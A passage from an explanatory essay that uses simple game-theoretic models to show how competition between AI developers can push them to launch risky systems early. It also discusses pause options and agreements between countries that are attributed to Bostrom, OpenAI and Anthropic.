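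### Rivals who won't wait

All these models have a single decision-maker, but an AI developer has competitors. Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 5% risk of ruin or in a year with a 3% risk, while a rival's system carries a 20% risk. Suppose whichever system launches first determines the outcome. If the rival has more than about a 12% chance of launching during that year, waiting increases the total risk.

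This argument works only if the careful developer's launch would stop the rival from causing ruin, for example by providing a defence against the rival's system. If the rival would launch anyway and be just as dangerous, the careful developer's launching now as well would raise the total risk of ruin from 20% to 24%.

The argument also causes problems when every developer uses it. Suppose two equally careful developers can each launch now with a 10% risk of ruin or wait a year and launch with a 4% risk. If they launch together, each has an even chance of being first, and the first launch again determines the outcome. Each developer values its own success at 1, the other's success at w and ruin at 0.

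If both wait, each can expect 0.96 × (1 + w)/2. A developer that launches now while the other waits can expect 0.90, which is better whenever w is below 0.875. If the other launches now, waiting is worse for any w below 1. So unless each developer values the other's success almost as much as its own, both launch now, and everyone faces a 10% risk instead of 4%. Neither developer could have reduced that risk by waiting alone, because the other would have launched anyway.

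Real developers may also misjudge one another. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five can use that belief to justify hurrying.

A developer can escape this trap only by changing what other developers do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposed that leading AI companies share ways to reduce racing, and raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down as it approached systems that can improve themselves.

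Bostrom compares several kinds of pause. A leading developer could use its lead for extra safety work, which is relatively unlikely to backfire because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are at most a few months ahead. A government ban could last longer, but it might exempt military projects or become permanent. An international ban would cover more rivals, but it could lead to oppressive enforcement or leave AI development to the countries that refused to join. Like Anthropic, Bostrom warns that a pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

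Bostrom thinks the United States and China might still agree to something more limited, such as suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. In the example with two developers, such an agreement would let both wait until the risk fell to 4%, as long as each would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by launching first.
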